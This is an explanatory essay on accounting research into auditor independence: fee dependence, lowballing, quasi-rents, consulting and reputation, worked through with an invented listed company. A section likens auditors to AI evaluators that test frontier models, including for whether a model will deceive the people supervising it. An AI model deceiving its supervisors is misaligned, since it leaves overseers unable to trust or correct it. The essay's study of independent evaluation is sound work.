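# Client importance and audit quality: what accounting research suggests for AI evaluators

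## What does an auditor do, and why does it matter who pays?

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's yearly accounts and gives a short published opinion on whether they present a fair picture under the accounting rules. Shareholders, lenders and potential investors rely on that opinion because they cannot go through the company's books themselves. But the company chooses and pays the auditor. Since the early 1980s, accounting researchers have studied whether auditors are more lenient with the clients that pay them the most. They call this subject client importance, meaning the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client.

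American companies were paying for audits long before the law required them to. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) examines the old annual reports of 1,528 US companies. Fewer than 30% of public companies had an auditor in 1900, and about 80% had one in 1933, the year before Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and made audits compulsory for companies listed on stock exchanges. Managers had a reason to hire auditors voluntarily, because investors are more willing to put money into a company when they trust its accounts. Companies also tended to pick auditors that had many clients and depended heavily on none of them. They may have wanted to show investors that their auditor was independent, or they may just have picked large, well-known firms.

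The people drafting the new rules considered using federal auditors instead. According to Bourveau and colleagues, leading accountants talked them out of it by arguing that the profession already had the expertise and independence, and that a government service would be costly and inefficient. Companies therefore kept paying their auditors, and the objection to this persisted. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, cite two classic statements of it. In 1961, the auditing theorists Mautz and Sharaf described financial dependence on clients as a "built-in anti-independence factor". In 1978, the Cohen Commission, which the American accounting profession set up to review auditors' responsibilities, observed that complete independence is a practical impossibility while the client hires and pays the auditor.

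### One audit, from appointment to opinion

Take an invented company, Harrow Pumps, with shares on the New York Stock Exchange. Under the current US rule, the eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, the choice of auditor belongs to Harrow's audit committee, a group of directors who may take no consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work and settles its disagreements with management. Harrow has to provide the money. Several accounting firms bid, perhaps below cost in the hope of profitable later years. The winner agrees the terms with the committee and records them in an engagement letter, as the PCAOB's *AS 1301* (2012) requires. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, regulates the auditors of US public companies.)

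Congress gave audit committees this role in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after a run of accounting scandals. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) explains that an auditor may lack the incentive to raise concerns if it sees management as its employer, with the power to hire it, fire it and set its pay. Putting independent directors in between reduces management's power over the auditor, but an auditor that loses Harrow as a client still loses Harrow's fee, whoever hired it. In private companies, managers may pick the auditor without involving an audit committee. *Auditor Size, Partner-Specialization, and Private Company Audit Adjustments*, a study of American securities brokers, gives this as one reason why auditors of private companies have relatively weak incentives to compete on quality.

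Once appointed, the auditor's staff test the records. They match invoices to deliveries, write to customers to confirm what they owe, and watch the company count its stock. Suppose they find that Harrow booked a large order in December, but the pumps didn't leave the warehouse until January. The early booking accounts for $6 million of its reported $40 million profit. An error of that size is material, meaning large enough to matter to someone deciding whether to buy the shares. The auditor asks Harrow to correct it. The PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires the auditor to consider any uncorrected misstatements before forming its opinion, and to weigh evidence that contradicts the accounts as well as evidence that supports them.

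Harrow's finance director refuses, arguing that the customer took ownership in December and that the auditor has misread the contract. Accounting disputes often leave room for such arguments, so an auditor can give way without anyone lying.

If the auditor stands firm, it can take the dispute to the audit committee. It can issue a qualified opinion, meaning the accounts are fair except for the disputed item, or an adverse opinion, meaning they are not fair as a whole. It can also decline to give an opinion, or resign. These are strong threats to a listed company because, as Reynolds and Francis point out, the SEC does not allow a company to file accounts that carry a qualified or adverse opinion on its accounting. Harrow's least damaging option is then to correct the figure, or to bargain over part of it.

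All of that happens in private. When the company publishes its accounts, readers see the same clean opinion whether the auditor won the argument, compromised or gave in. This is the main reason the effect of fees on auditors is hard to study.

Investors who lose money because of bad accounts have some recourse. Before 1933 they could seldom sue an auditor for ordinary carelessness, because that claim belonged to the auditor's client. The Securities Act of 1933 extended the auditor's liability to third parties, as Bourveau and colleagues explain. Harrow's auditor could therefore lose the fee if it insists on the correction, but it risks a lawsuit and some damage to its reputation if it doesn't and the error later comes out.

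### Finding an error and reporting it

The economist Linda DeAngelo gave the research its standard definition of audit quality in 1981. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote it: the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting system and also report it. Strictly, then, DeAngelo defined what the market believes about an auditor. Later writers mostly drop that qualification and mean the actual chance, as Vortelinos and Papaioannou (2025), in *External Audit Quality*, do when they summarise her. Written out, it is a product:

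*audit quality = chance of finding a material misstatement × chance of reporting it once found*

If Harrow's auditor has a 90% chance of finding the early booking and a 50% chance of insisting on the correction once it has found it, audit quality is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Perfect detection would raise that only to 50%. Increasing the chance of insisting on the correction to 90%, with detection unchanged, would raise it to 81%.

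The chance of finding the error depends on the auditor's competence, which includes skill, hours and knowledge of the industry. The chance of reporting it depends on independence, which is the auditor's willingness to report a problem whatever the client wants. Fee dependence, the auditor's exposure to losing income if an important client leaves, mainly threatens reporting. Having Harrow as a big client doesn't make the auditor's staff worse at matching invoices, but it gives the auditor more to lose by telling Harrow something it doesn't want to hear. Fee dependence can also affect detection, because an auditor afraid of an awkward discovery can choose not to look very hard.

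Detection may even be better at an important client, because the audit firm sends its best people. This is a problem for anyone who can observe only audit quality, the product of the detection and reporting rates. For example, an auditor might find 95% of the errors at an important client and report half of those, or 47.5% of all errors. At a minor client, its junior staff might find 60% of the errors and report 80% of those, or 48% of all errors. The two audits look almost equally good from outside, even though the auditor is less independent of the important client.

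Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, cite DeAngelo's definition alongside a broader one from DeFond and Zhang (2014), for whom better auditing means "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality". DeAngelo's definition suits clear breaches of the rules, while DeFond and Zhang's also covers accounts that break no rule but consistently flatter the company, which a good auditor would have challenged.

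The overall quality of audits is disputed. The chair of the PCAOB has called a 46% rate of deficiencies in its inspections "unacceptably high". Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, reply that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. They estimate that the market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, is about 0.025% of average market value a year. These figures measure different things. Inspectors can find fault with the work behind a correct opinion, while a restatement happens only after someone has brought an error to light. An error that an auditor found and kept quiet about may well never lead to a restatement.

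### Going-concern opinions and discretionary accruals

Researchers cannot observe the argument between Harrow and its auditor, so they look for signs of it in published documents. Most studies of client importance use one of two such signs.

A going-concern opinion is an audit report stating substantial doubt that the company will survive the next year. Accounts normally assume that a company will stay in business, and the PCAOB's *AS 2415* requires the auditor to consider whether that assumption holds for up to a year after the date of the accounts. The auditor starts with warning signs such as repeated losses, a loan default or the loss of a major customer. If these raise substantial doubt, it assesses whether management's plans to borrow, sell assets or cut spending are likely to work. If the doubt remains, the auditor must add a paragraph to its report that uses the words "substantial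 doubt" and "going concern". It may not use conditional wording, such as saying that there may be doubt if losses continue.

Researchers like this outcome because the auditor makes the decision and the opinion is public. Reynolds and Francis cite earlier evidence that companies change auditors more often after receiving a going-concern opinion, so issuing one also puts the auditor's fee at risk. These opinions are rare, even among companies in trouble. Of the 2,439 companies in their data with a loss or negative cash flow from operations in 1996, 9.2% received one. A typical study takes companies in similar distress and checks whether those that matter more to their auditor are less likely to receive the opinion.

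A single missing warning is weak evidence of a poor audit. The PCAOB expressly says that auditors are not responsible for predicting the future, and that a company's collapse within the year does not in itself show that the auditor did poor work. Vortelinos and Papaioannou's review, by contrast, cites the view that failing to warn about a distressed company is a clear sign of a deficient audit. A pattern of missing warnings across hundreds of companies is better evidence, but studies of such patterns cover only companies near failure, so they would never include Harrow, with its $40 million profit.

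For healthy companies, researchers look at accruals. An accrual is the part of profit that has not arrived as cash, such as a sale on credit, or that rests on an estimate, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Suppose Harrow reports its $40 million of profit but took in only $28 million of cash from operations. Its accruals are the $12 million difference. Much of that is ordinary business, since a growing company has more unpaid invoices. To estimate how much, the researcher fits a statistical model to other companies, usually one that predicts accruals from sales growth and the amount of plant and equipment. If the model predicts about $9 million for a company like Harrow, the remaining $3 million are its discretionary accruals, the part of reported earnings that researchers attribute to management's accounting choices. Large negative values count too, because managers sometimes hide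 profit in a good year to report it in a bad one.

In principle, a strict auditor leaves management less room for such choices, so Vortelinos and Papaioannou describe low discretionary accruals as the usual sign of an effective audit. The measure works for almost any company with published accounts, and it picks up accounts that are flattering but legal. But it is rough, because the $3 million may come from an unusual contract that the model doesn't account for. The figure also depends on what management tried as well as what the auditor allowed, so a company with cautious accounting and a lax auditor can look better than one with aggressive accounting and a strict auditor.

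### Firm, office and partner

To test whether important clients get softer treatment, a researcher also has to decide whom the client is important to. Suppose Harrow pays $2 million a year for its audit. If the accounting firm takes in $4 billion a year, Harrow provides 0.05% of its revenue. The local office that does the work takes in $25 million, so Harrow provides 8% of that. The partner in charge handles clients who pay $5 million in total, and Harrow accounts for 40% of it. Losing Harrow would hardly affect the firm, but it might hurt the partner for a few years.

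Real figures show a similar pattern. Reynolds and Francis examined 1996 data on US companies audited by the largest international accounting firms (six at the time, later the Big Five), using clients' sales as a stand-in for fees. No firm's largest client made up as much as 0.2% of the sales the firm audited nationwide, but the average client made up about 8% of the sales its local office audited. The 499 offices had an average of 13.5 public clients each, ranging from one to 139.

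The office matters because it signs up the client, runs the audit and issues the report, and because its staff and partners bear the loss if the client leaves. In 1996, SEC commissioner Steven Wallman expressed concern about cases in which an office or a partner drew a "material percentage of revenues" from one client or group of clients. But the opinion carries the firm's name, and the firm pays when investors sue, so partners elsewhere have a reason to monitor the office. A study that finds no leniency towards the firm's biggest clients can therefore miss leniency in an office, and office-level data can obscure a partner's dependence on one company.

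### The same question for AI evaluators

A similar relationship is now forming between AI developers and AI evaluators, which are outside organisations that test developers' models or check their safety claims. They test, for example, whether a model can help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon, and whether it will deceive the people supervising it. The results serve both the developer, which may use them to decide whether and how to release the model, and governments, customers and members of the public, who cannot run the tests themselves. An evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to examine a model before release. Some evaluators also take money from the developer, while others rely on grants. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose models, so an evaluator that offends one of them cannot easily replace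 it. An evaluator that finds a dangerous capability may then face the same choice that Harrow's auditor faced over the pumps.

Auditing's long record on that choice raises two questions. Do auditors go easier on the clients they depend on, or does the fear of losing their reputation, and other clients with it, keep them honest? If reputation does keep auditors honest, would it do the same for AI evaluators, a handful of young organisations with very few developers to work for?

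## How can winning a client cheaply tie an auditor to it?

If Harrow Pumps dismisses its auditor, the auditor loses Harrow's fee but no longer has to pay people to do the audit, so its real loss is the part of the fee above the cost of the work. Without that loss, the auditor would have no financial reason to give way over the pumps. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, explained why the loss can be large even when accounting firms compete fiercely for each client, though one might expect competition to bring it close to zero. Lowballing means bidding below cost for a new audit in the expectation of profitable later years.

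Changing auditors creates two costs in DeAngelo's model, which *Transaction Costs and Competition among Audit Firms in Local Markets* (Chu, Simunic and colleagues, 2014) restates. The first is the new auditor's start-up cost, which it bears once, in the first year, to learn such things as how the client's transactions flow through its systems, how good its internal controls are, and whether its managers are competent and honest. The second is the client's switching cost, because its managers must spend time comparing bids and explaining the company to a new team. The model assumes that all accounting firms do equally good work at the same yearly cost, so the current auditor's only advantage is that keeping it avoids both of these costs.

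### The model in numbers

Suppose auditing Harrow costs any firm A = 100 a year. A new auditor also has a start-up cost of K = 40 in its first year, and Harrow has a switching cost of S = 20 each time it changes auditors. The interest rate is r = 10%. Harrow and its auditor can renegotiate the fee every year.

Take the later years first. If Harrow leaves, a rival that only wants to break even must still recover its start-up cost of 40 at some point, and Harrow must bear its own switching cost of 20. Leaving therefore costs Harrow 60 more, in today's money, than staying with an auditor that charges exactly 100 a year for ever. The existing auditor can take advantage of this. It can add a yearly margin to its fee, and Harrow will stay as long as all the margins together are worth no more than 60 today. A margin received now and every year afterwards is worth (1+r)/r times its yearly amount,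 or 11 times at 10% interest. The largest margin the auditor can charge is therefore:

*later margin = r(K+S)/(1+r) = 0.1 × 60/1.1 = 5.45*

The later fee is about 105.5. Economists call the margin over cost a quasi-rent. It looks like pure profit in any one year, but it repays an investment the auditor made at the start.

When Harrow first invites bids, every bidder can foresee this. The winner will collect 5.45 a year from the second year on, and that stream is worth 54.5 in the first year. Since each firm would rather win the audit at a slightly lower price than lose it, competition pushes the first fee down until it is 54.5 below the first-year cost of 140:

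*first fee = A + K − (K+S)/(1+r) = A + (rK−S)/(1+r) = 85.5*

| | Cost to the auditor | Fee | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 140 | 85.5 | −54.5 |
| Each later year | 100 | 105.5 | +5.5 |

Over the whole relationship the auditor earns no more than a normal return. But at the start of any later year, the first-year loss is in the past, and the auditor expects to earn that year's margin and all the ones after it. Together these margins are worth 60, the sum of K and S, and the auditor loses them if Harrow dismisses it. The expected future income that an auditor would lose by displeasing a client is called an economic bond.

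On Harrow's actual fee of $2 million a year, the bond would be about $1.1 million, or a little over half a year's fee. Its size also depends on how hard the client is to learn and to leave, so an auditor can be tied much more closely to one client than to another that pays the same fee. Studies of client importance mostly measure the fee. The model also assumes that the auditor can move its staff to other paying work as soon as Harrow leaves. An office or a partner who cannot do that loses more than the quasi-rent.

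Large clients may also find it harder to change auditors. Chu and colleagues argue that both costs of changing auditors increase with the client's size relative to the office taking it on, since a big new client stretches the office's staff. In US data for 2000 to 2011, they found that auditors charged existing clients more where fewer local firms were big enough to compete for them. This could be because auditors set their fees by how easily a client could leave, but it could also be ordinary market power. They know of no research that has directly measured the costs of changing auditors.

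### Does the low first bid do any harm?

Regulators were worried about low first bids before DeAngelo wrote. The Cohen Commission (1978) said that an auditor that accepts early losses and expects to recover them from later fees is in the same position as one whose client still owes it for the previous year's audit. The AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, already held that an auditor with such unpaid fees lacked independence, because a creditor has an interest in the client's financial success. The Commission asked the AICPA's ethics division to consider the problem, but it had only allegations to go on. It had tried to research how accounting firms set their prices and could not get the information.

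DeAngelo argues that a low first bid is a response to the expected quasi-rents and does not itself impair independence. By the time Harrow and its auditor argue about the pumps, the first-year loss of 54.5 is a sunk cost, which the auditor cannot recover whatever it decides. It can still lose the 60 of future margins. If a careless treasurer had paid the full 140 in the first year, the auditor would have lost nothing that year but would still have 60 at stake in the argument. So the auditor does have an interest in keeping the client, as the Commission said, but the cheap bid is not the cause the Commission took it to be.

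A ban on low first bids would therefore leave the bond in place, and in the model would even make it larger. If the law required every new auditor to charge at least 140 in its first year, no rival could win Harrow with a low first-year fee. Switching would cost Harrow that 140 plus its own switching cost of 20, so the existing auditor could raise its fee from 105.5 to as much as 160. Rivals might get round the rule by promising low fees for later years, but until they did, it would protect existing auditors from competition.

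Regulators remained concerned despite this argument. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, trace the same concern through congressional reports of 1977 and 1985 and an SEC statement in 2000. China's finance ministry issued rules against first-year discounts in 2010. Barua and colleagues side with DeAngelo, arguing that the regulators' view has no basis in rational economic behaviour because sunk costs should not affect later decisions. Their reasoning rebuts the claim that auditors give way to recoup past losses, but it doesn't address future margins, which a rational auditor would certainly take into account.

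The Commission's second complaint about cheap audits was that they lead to careless work. Some firms told clients they would bill at up to 50% below their normal rates. In the Commission's survey of auditors, 58% of those still in practice admitted signing for audit steps they had not carried out, and respondents mostly blamed pressure on their time budgets. More than half thought the fees negotiated with clients had too much influence on those budgets. Careless work affects the chance of finding an error, whereas the bond mainly affects the chance of reporting it.

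In theory, a low fee should make no difference here either. Once the fee is fixed, each hour an auditor skips saves the firm the same amount whether the fee is 85 or 140. But if firms set the hours for a job according to the fee, as many respondents believed, a low-fee audit will get fewer hours. The Commission's study of legal cases found no audit failures caused by a time budget, although it noted that such a cause would probably come to light only in interviews with the staff involved, which it did not conduct.

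### Are first-year audits really cheap?

The first-year discount in the model is easy to misread because it reflects only Harrow's switching cost. The later fee of 105.5 exceeds the first fee of 85.5 by 20, which is exactly that cost. The auditor's start-up cost affects both fees equally, so it doesn't change the difference between them. If Harrow could change auditors at no cost, its fee would be 103.6 every year, including the first, and there would be no discount to see. The auditor would still lose 36.4 in the first year and have 40 at stake in every year after that.

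Simon and Francis reported discounts in 1988, and Barua and colleagues found that 27 of 34 studies published between 2011 and 2018 did too. But Barua and colleagues also identified a flaw in how most of these studies measured fees. When a company changes auditors during the year, the outgoing auditor has usually already reviewed at least one set of quarterly accounts, and the incoming auditor does the rest of the work. US rules require the company to disclose only the incoming auditor's fee, so researchers were often comparing the price of part of a year's work with the price of a full year's.

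Barua and colleagues examined 3,102 changes of auditor between 2004 and 2015. Only 17% took place in the first quarter of the company's financial year, and 62% of the companies disclosed the new auditor's fee alone. They corrected for the problem in three ways:

- Among companies that disclosed what they paid both auditors, the combined fee was higher than normal in the year of the change.
- In the new auditor's first full year, they found no sign of a discount.
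- When they used the date of appointment to estimate what the new auditor would have charged for a complete first year, that fee was also higher than normal.

This is strong evidence against discounts in recent American data, at least on average. It bears less on Simon and Francis's result, because the SEC did not make quarterly reviews compulsory until 2000. It also conflicts with the simplest version of DeAngelo's model, in which the first fee can never be higher than the later ones. Her model assumes that identical firms compete until none makes a profit. Chan (1999) instead modelled firms that specialise in different kinds of client. In that model, competition still naturally leads to lowballing, but Barua and colleagues explain that it need not do so in every case, because a specialist faces weaker competition for the clients that suit it best.

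However, an auditor can be tied to a client even without charging a low first fee. Chu and colleagues point out that, in the formal model, weak competition raises only the first fee. The auditor's later margin still depends on the costs of changing auditors. If Barua and colleagues are right about the prices, auditors may be keeping more of the quasi-rent instead of giving it back to the client through a lower first fee.

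The high first-year fees also bear on Simunic and Stein's 1986 objection that nobody had shown that auditors have a significant learning curve, on which DeAngelo's argument depends. Barua and colleagues explain the higher fees partly by the new auditor having to repeat work that the previous one had done earlier in the year. That is a real cost of changing auditors, though it isn't quite the same as learning. Several of the substandard audits that the Cohen Commission studied were in an auditor's first or second year with the client, which is some indirect evidence that knowing the company matters. Neither source gives the size of the start-up cost.

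Barua and colleagues found no link between discounts on first audits in the United States and lower audit quality, as measured by restatements, going-concern opinions, reports of weak internal controls and abnormal accruals. They cite one study of Chinese companies, by Huang and colleagues (2015), that found more regulatory sanctions and more earnings manipulation after discounts, but only where the partners who signed the audit had also changed. The American result fits DeAngelo's claim that the low price is harmless in itself. It doesn't show whether the auditor's tie to the client is harmless, since that would require comparing clients that are cheap for the auditor to leave with clients that are expensive to leave.

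### When can the client use the bond?

An auditor with 60 at stake will not necessarily give way. Magee and Tseng (1990), in *Audit Pricing and Independence*, examined when quasi-rents threaten independence. Much depends on what the client could get from another auditor. Suppose every competent auditor would say that Harrow's pumps belong in January's sales. Harrow would gain nothing by dismissing its auditor, because the next would demand the same correction. The Cohen Commission wrote that management can look for a more compliant auditor, "if one can be found". A threat of dismissal is more convincing when auditors might honestly disagree, as they might over an ambiguous contract, because the client can then hope for a different answer without finding a dishonest firm.

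The rules on changing auditors are meant to make that search harder. By 1978, professional standards required a prospective auditor to ask the previous one about disagreements with management. The SEC required companies to report a change of auditor and gave the outgoing firm a chance to explain any disputes from the preceding two years. The Commission welcomed both rules.

In DeAngelo's model, such rules can also increase S, if they make every change of auditor more expensive for the client. The existing auditor can then charge more and has more to lose. Adding 20 to Harrow's switching cost would increase the stake from 60 to 80. But a rule that exposes disputes mostly hurts companies that dismiss an auditor because of a dispute, since a company that changes auditors for an ordinary reason has little to explain. The rule can therefore weaken a client's threat to dismiss its auditor without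 adding much to the auditor's stake in keeping the client.

The credibility of the client's threat to leave also depends on how much of the gain from staying together goes to the auditor. At a fee of 105.5, Harrow is indifferent between staying and leaving, so it loses nothing by carrying out the threat. If the auditor charged 103 instead, Harrow would save about 2.45 a year by staying, which is worth 27 in today's money. The auditor would have the other 33 of the 60 at stake, so both would lose something if they parted. Harrow would then leave over the pumps only if a more flattering figure were worth more than 27 to it. An auditor can therefore gain some independence by charging less than the most its client would accept.

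Clients may also bargain for a bigger share. According to *Imperfect Competition in Audit Markets and Its Effect on the Demand for Audit-Related Services* (1995), switching costs can reduce an auditor's rents, to the client's benefit, when the auditor's advantage comes from having lower costs than its rivals. High switching costs therefore do not always mean that the auditor has a lot to lose.

The auditor's choice also depends on its own estimate of the risks. If it thinks standing firm carries a 50% chance of dismissal, standing firm costs it 30 on average. A purely self-interested auditor would give way only if the expected cost of doing so, from lawsuits and from losing other clients through damage to its reputation, was below 30.

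Real auditors may not do this calculation consciously. *Contingent economic rents* (2002) proposes that income which depends on keeping a client can bias an auditor's judgement while the auditor is still weighing the evidence. An auditor biased in this way would sincerely believe that the customer had taken ownership of the pumps in December, and would not notice having made a concession to the client.

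These ideas are hard to check in real audits. According to *A Multiperiod Model and Experimental Evidence of Independence and "Lowballing"*, theories of lowballing had gone untested mainly because field data were lacking. The study used laboratory markets instead.

### What consulting adds to the bond

Accounting firms also sell consulting, tax advice and other non-audit services to the companies they audit, and regulators have worried about this income for as long as they have worried about lowballing. In 1977, the SEC's chairman, Harold Williams, told Congress there was a "serious question" whether consulting income was too great a threat to the appearance of independence, if not to independence itself (SEC, 1979). By 2000, the SEC was concerned that the firms were becoming mainly business advisers. According to Barua and colleagues, it also feared that they were selling audits cheaply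 as "loss leaders" to win more lucrative consulting contracts.

Profits that any successor could earn just as easily do not tie an auditor more closely to its client. Suppose that whoever audits Harrow also gets consulting work that brings in 10 a year above its cost. Every firm bidding for the audit will count on that 10, so competition will reduce the audit fee by the same amount, to 75.5 in the first year and 95.5 later. The audit becomes a loss leader, as the SEC feared, but the auditor's total margin in later years is still 5.45, and it still has 60 at stake.

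Consulting does tie the auditor more closely to the client when it gives the auditor an advantage over rivals. In 1984 Simunic analysed one such advantage, the knowledge that an accounting firm can share between its auditing and its consulting. A firm that installed Harrow's stock-control system already knows how the stock records work when it audits them. If a rival would have to spend another 30 to learn this, the start-up cost rises from 40 to 70, the later fee to 108.2, and the auditor's stake from 60 to 90.

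The shared knowledge that makes the work more efficient therefore also strengthens the auditor's bond with the client. A ban on consulting for audit clients would remove both effects, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often auditors give in to clients. The Cohen Commission thought a ban was not worthwhile and recommended instead that companies disclose the services they bought. Some of its research suggested that consulting improved audits, and it found only one case, at a company called Westec, in which other services had compromised an auditor. When it asked critics for more examples, it received none. But a lack of known cases is weak evidence when compromises happen in private, and the Commission acknowledged that a significant minority of users still believed that some of these services impaired independence.

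Consulting also gives the client a more convenient threat. If Harrow dismisses its auditor, it has to train a new audit team and report the change to the SEC. It can cancel consulting contracts one at a time without doing either. If the consulting earns the firm 10 a year more than its consultants could earn elsewhere, losing it for good would cost the firm 110 in today's money, nearly twice what it would lose with the audit. If the consultants could earn just as much from another client, losing the contract would cost the firm almost nothing, however large the contract was. A limit on non-audit fees would therefore restrict some large contracts that give the client no leverage and allow some small, very profitable ones that do.

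## When does reputation outweigh the fee?

If Harrow Pumps were its auditor's only client, the auditor would have 60 to lose by insisting on the correction, and little to lose by giving way unless it was sued. But most auditors have other clients that also pay quasi-rents. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that this other income makes an auditor more independent of any one client. If the auditor lets the early booking stand and the error later comes out, it may lose other clients and the future margins on their audits. Simunic and Stein explain that DeAngelo treats those margins as a "collateral bond", a kind of deposit that the auditor forfeits if it is caught cheating. A firm with many clients has more to lose, so she expected larger firms to be more independent.

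The quasi-rents that tie the auditor to Harrow therefore also help keep it honest with everyone else. Arruñada (2000) points out in *Audit Quality* that many models of auditors include only one client, which makes quasi-rents look purely harmful.

### Why future profits can keep a seller honest

DeAngelo's argument is a special case of a more general one. In 1981 the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler asked how buyers can trust a seller when they cannot judge quality before they pay and cannot enforce a promise in court. They answered that an honest seller must earn more than its costs, so that it has future profits to lose if it cheats. Suppose a paint maker earns a margin of 5 a year on good paint, and could save 30 once by selling paint that peels after a year. At 10% interest its future margins are worth 50, which is more than it would save by cheating. If competition cut the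 margin to 2, they would be worth only 20, and the maker would earn more by cheating.

Competition normally cuts margins, but in Klein and Leffler's account, honest firms compete partly by investing in things that lose their value if customers stop trusting the firm, such as a brand name. The margin then repays the investment, much as Harrow's later fees repay the auditor's first-year loss. Arruñada credits DeAngelo with applying this idea to auditing, where the main investment is knowledge of the clients. He considers this safeguard inexpensive because auditors need that knowledge for their work anyway. Advertising also gives auditors something to lose, but it costs money. Limits on who may enter the profession give them something to lose by raising prices.

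People who buy paint want it to be good, but a company may want a bad audit. Arruñada argues that companies usually want a strict auditor, but that one in financial trouble may prefer a compliant auditor that outsiders believe is strict. Harrow is unlikely to punish its auditor for doing what it asked, so the punishment has to come from the auditor's other clients.

Those clients have reason to be angry, because if lenders and investors assume all of a firm's audits are about equally good, a scandal at Harrow casts doubt on every company that uses the same auditor. A healthy company can stay with the firm and accept that lenders trust its accounts less, or it can leave and bear the cost of switching. Unlike Harrow's investors, it can't sue the auditor for its losses. Arruñada thinks this helps explain why companies hire auditors for a year at a time, even though the relationships usually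 last 30 to 40 years. A yearly contract lets a client leave, or demand a lower fee, soon after its auditor's reputation suffers.

### How many other clients are enough?

A simplified condition brings these pieces together. An auditor that stands firm loses the quasi-rent *Q* from the client it has displeased. An auditor that gives way keeps *Q*, but there is a chance *p* that the error comes out. It would then lose a share *λ* of the quasi-rents *R* from its other clients, and pay legal costs *L*. A purely self-interested auditor gives way when

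*Q > p(λR + L)*

As an invented example, suppose all of an auditor's clients are equally profitable, the chance of exposure is 5%, exposure would cost the auditor half of its quasi-rents from other clients, and nobody sues. If the auditor has 50 clients, its expected loss from giving way to one of them is 0.05 × 0.5 × 49*Q*, or about 1.2*Q*. This is more than *Q*, so it does not give way. With 4 clients, the expected loss is only 0.05 × 0.5 × 3*Q*, or about 0.08*Q*, so it gives way. The break-even point is 41 clients.

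Only the courts could deter the auditor with 4 clients. *L* would have to exceed 18.5*Q*, which is about $21 million if *Q* is the roughly $1.1 million that Harrow's auditor has at stake. A firm that small may not have $21 million to lose. Few auditors of large listed companies have as few as 4 clients, but an AI evaluator easily could.

The break-even point is very sensitive to the chance of exposure and the share of business lost, and an auditor can only guess at either:

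| Chance of exposure | Share of other quasi-rents lost | Clients at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 21 |
| 5% | 50% | 41 |
| 2% | 50% | 101 |
| 5% | 10% | 201 |
| 2% | 10% | 501 |

Other assumptions matter too. If an auditor that stands firm has only a 50% chance of being dismissed, 21 clients are enough at the original 5% and 50%. But errors can take years to come out. If exposure comes three years later, the auditor with 50 clients faces an expected loss worth only 0.92*Q* today at 10% interest, so it gives way after all.

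Honest auditors can also lose their reputation. Arruñada describes reputation as an auditor's most sensitive asset and wants regulators to protect the reputations of firms that have done nothing wrong. Unfair blame also weakens the deterrent against giving way. If an auditor that stands firm still has a 2% chance of being publicly blamed, giving way adds only 3 percentage points to its risk, and the break-even rises from 41 clients to 68.

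The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a well-known version of the reputation argument in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*, a case about the audit of Continental Illinois Bank. Rothenberg (2016), in *Auditor Reputation Losses, Legal Liability Damages, and Standards*, quotes him as saying that two years' audit fees could not approach what the firm would lose if people thought it would hide a client's fraud. He concluded that joining in the fraud would have been irrational. But this compares the fees with the loss after exposure and ignores the chance that the fraud is never exposed. If the chance of exposure is only 5%, the loss has to be twenty times the gain to deter the auditor.

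Easterbrook acknowledged that the partners on the audit might have had different interests from their firm, though he expected a cover-up to end even the most promising career. The partner in charge of Harrow's audit draws 40% of their fees from Harrow, so the partner's other clients bring in only 1.5 times as much as Harrow. If the partner cares about no other clients, the expected loss from giving way is 0.04*Q*. Most of the damage would fall on partners elsewhere in the firm.

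Accounting firms can make a partner bear more of the firm's loss of reputation. Arruñada mentions paying partners according to the whole firm's results, moving them off a client after some years, and having staff from one area inspect the work of another. The same problem arises with offices. In the 1996 data that Reynolds and Francis used, the average office had 13.5 public clients, well below the break-even of 41. Whether such an office resists pressure from a client may depend on how much its partners care about the firm's clients in other cities.

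### Spread of income, size and lawsuits

DeAngelo's argument suggests that large firms are safer, but Arruñada thinks how a firm's income is spread across its clients may matter more than the firm's size, because large firms also tend to have large clients. His 1999 paper, *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors*, uses this point to defend consulting for audit clients. If consulting increases the quasi-rents from all of a firm's clients, the firm depends more on its clients as a group, so it is freer to displease any one of them.

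In the invented example, his argument holds only for firms with many clients. Suppose consulting raises the quasi-rent from every client from 60 to 90. The gain from giving way to one client then rises by 30 for both auditors. The expected loss rises by about 37 for the auditor with 50 clients, from 73.5 to 110, but by only 2.25 for the auditor with 4 clients, from 4.5 to 6.75. Consulting therefore adds more to whichever motive was already stronger. Arruñada recognises this and says the effect favours independence only above a certain level of diversification.

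The consulting also has to be spread fairly evenly across clients. If Harrow is the only one of the 50 clients to buy any, the auditor has 90 at stake with Harrow and still expects to lose only 73.5 by giving way. Outsiders would struggle to notice such a case. Arruñada observes that they can roughly estimate audit fees from the size of a firm's clients, but consulting fees vary much more. He would therefore make accounting firms disclose how concentrated their income is rather than impose a strict limit, which would suit some firms badly.

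Legal costs add to the deterrent, but they can also change how an auditor works. Arruñada warns that heavy penalties lead to defensive audits, in which the auditor relies only on evidence it could use in court. After ten years with Harrow, an auditor may have good reasons to trust or distrust the finance director's estimates. If it can't prove those reasons to a judge, it may leave them out of its opinion, and investors lose the benefit of what it knows.

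Light penalties can cause a different problem. In Rothenberg's model, an auditor that fears only for its reputation still does costly, careful work, because a failed audit makes clients doubt its ability. If lawmakers then introduce modest damages for auditors that fall short of professional standards, the auditor may decide to fall short and risk paying them. Its work can then be worse than when it feared only for its reputation. The model covers the effort an auditor puts into finding errors, so it doesn't directly address whether the auditor would report them.

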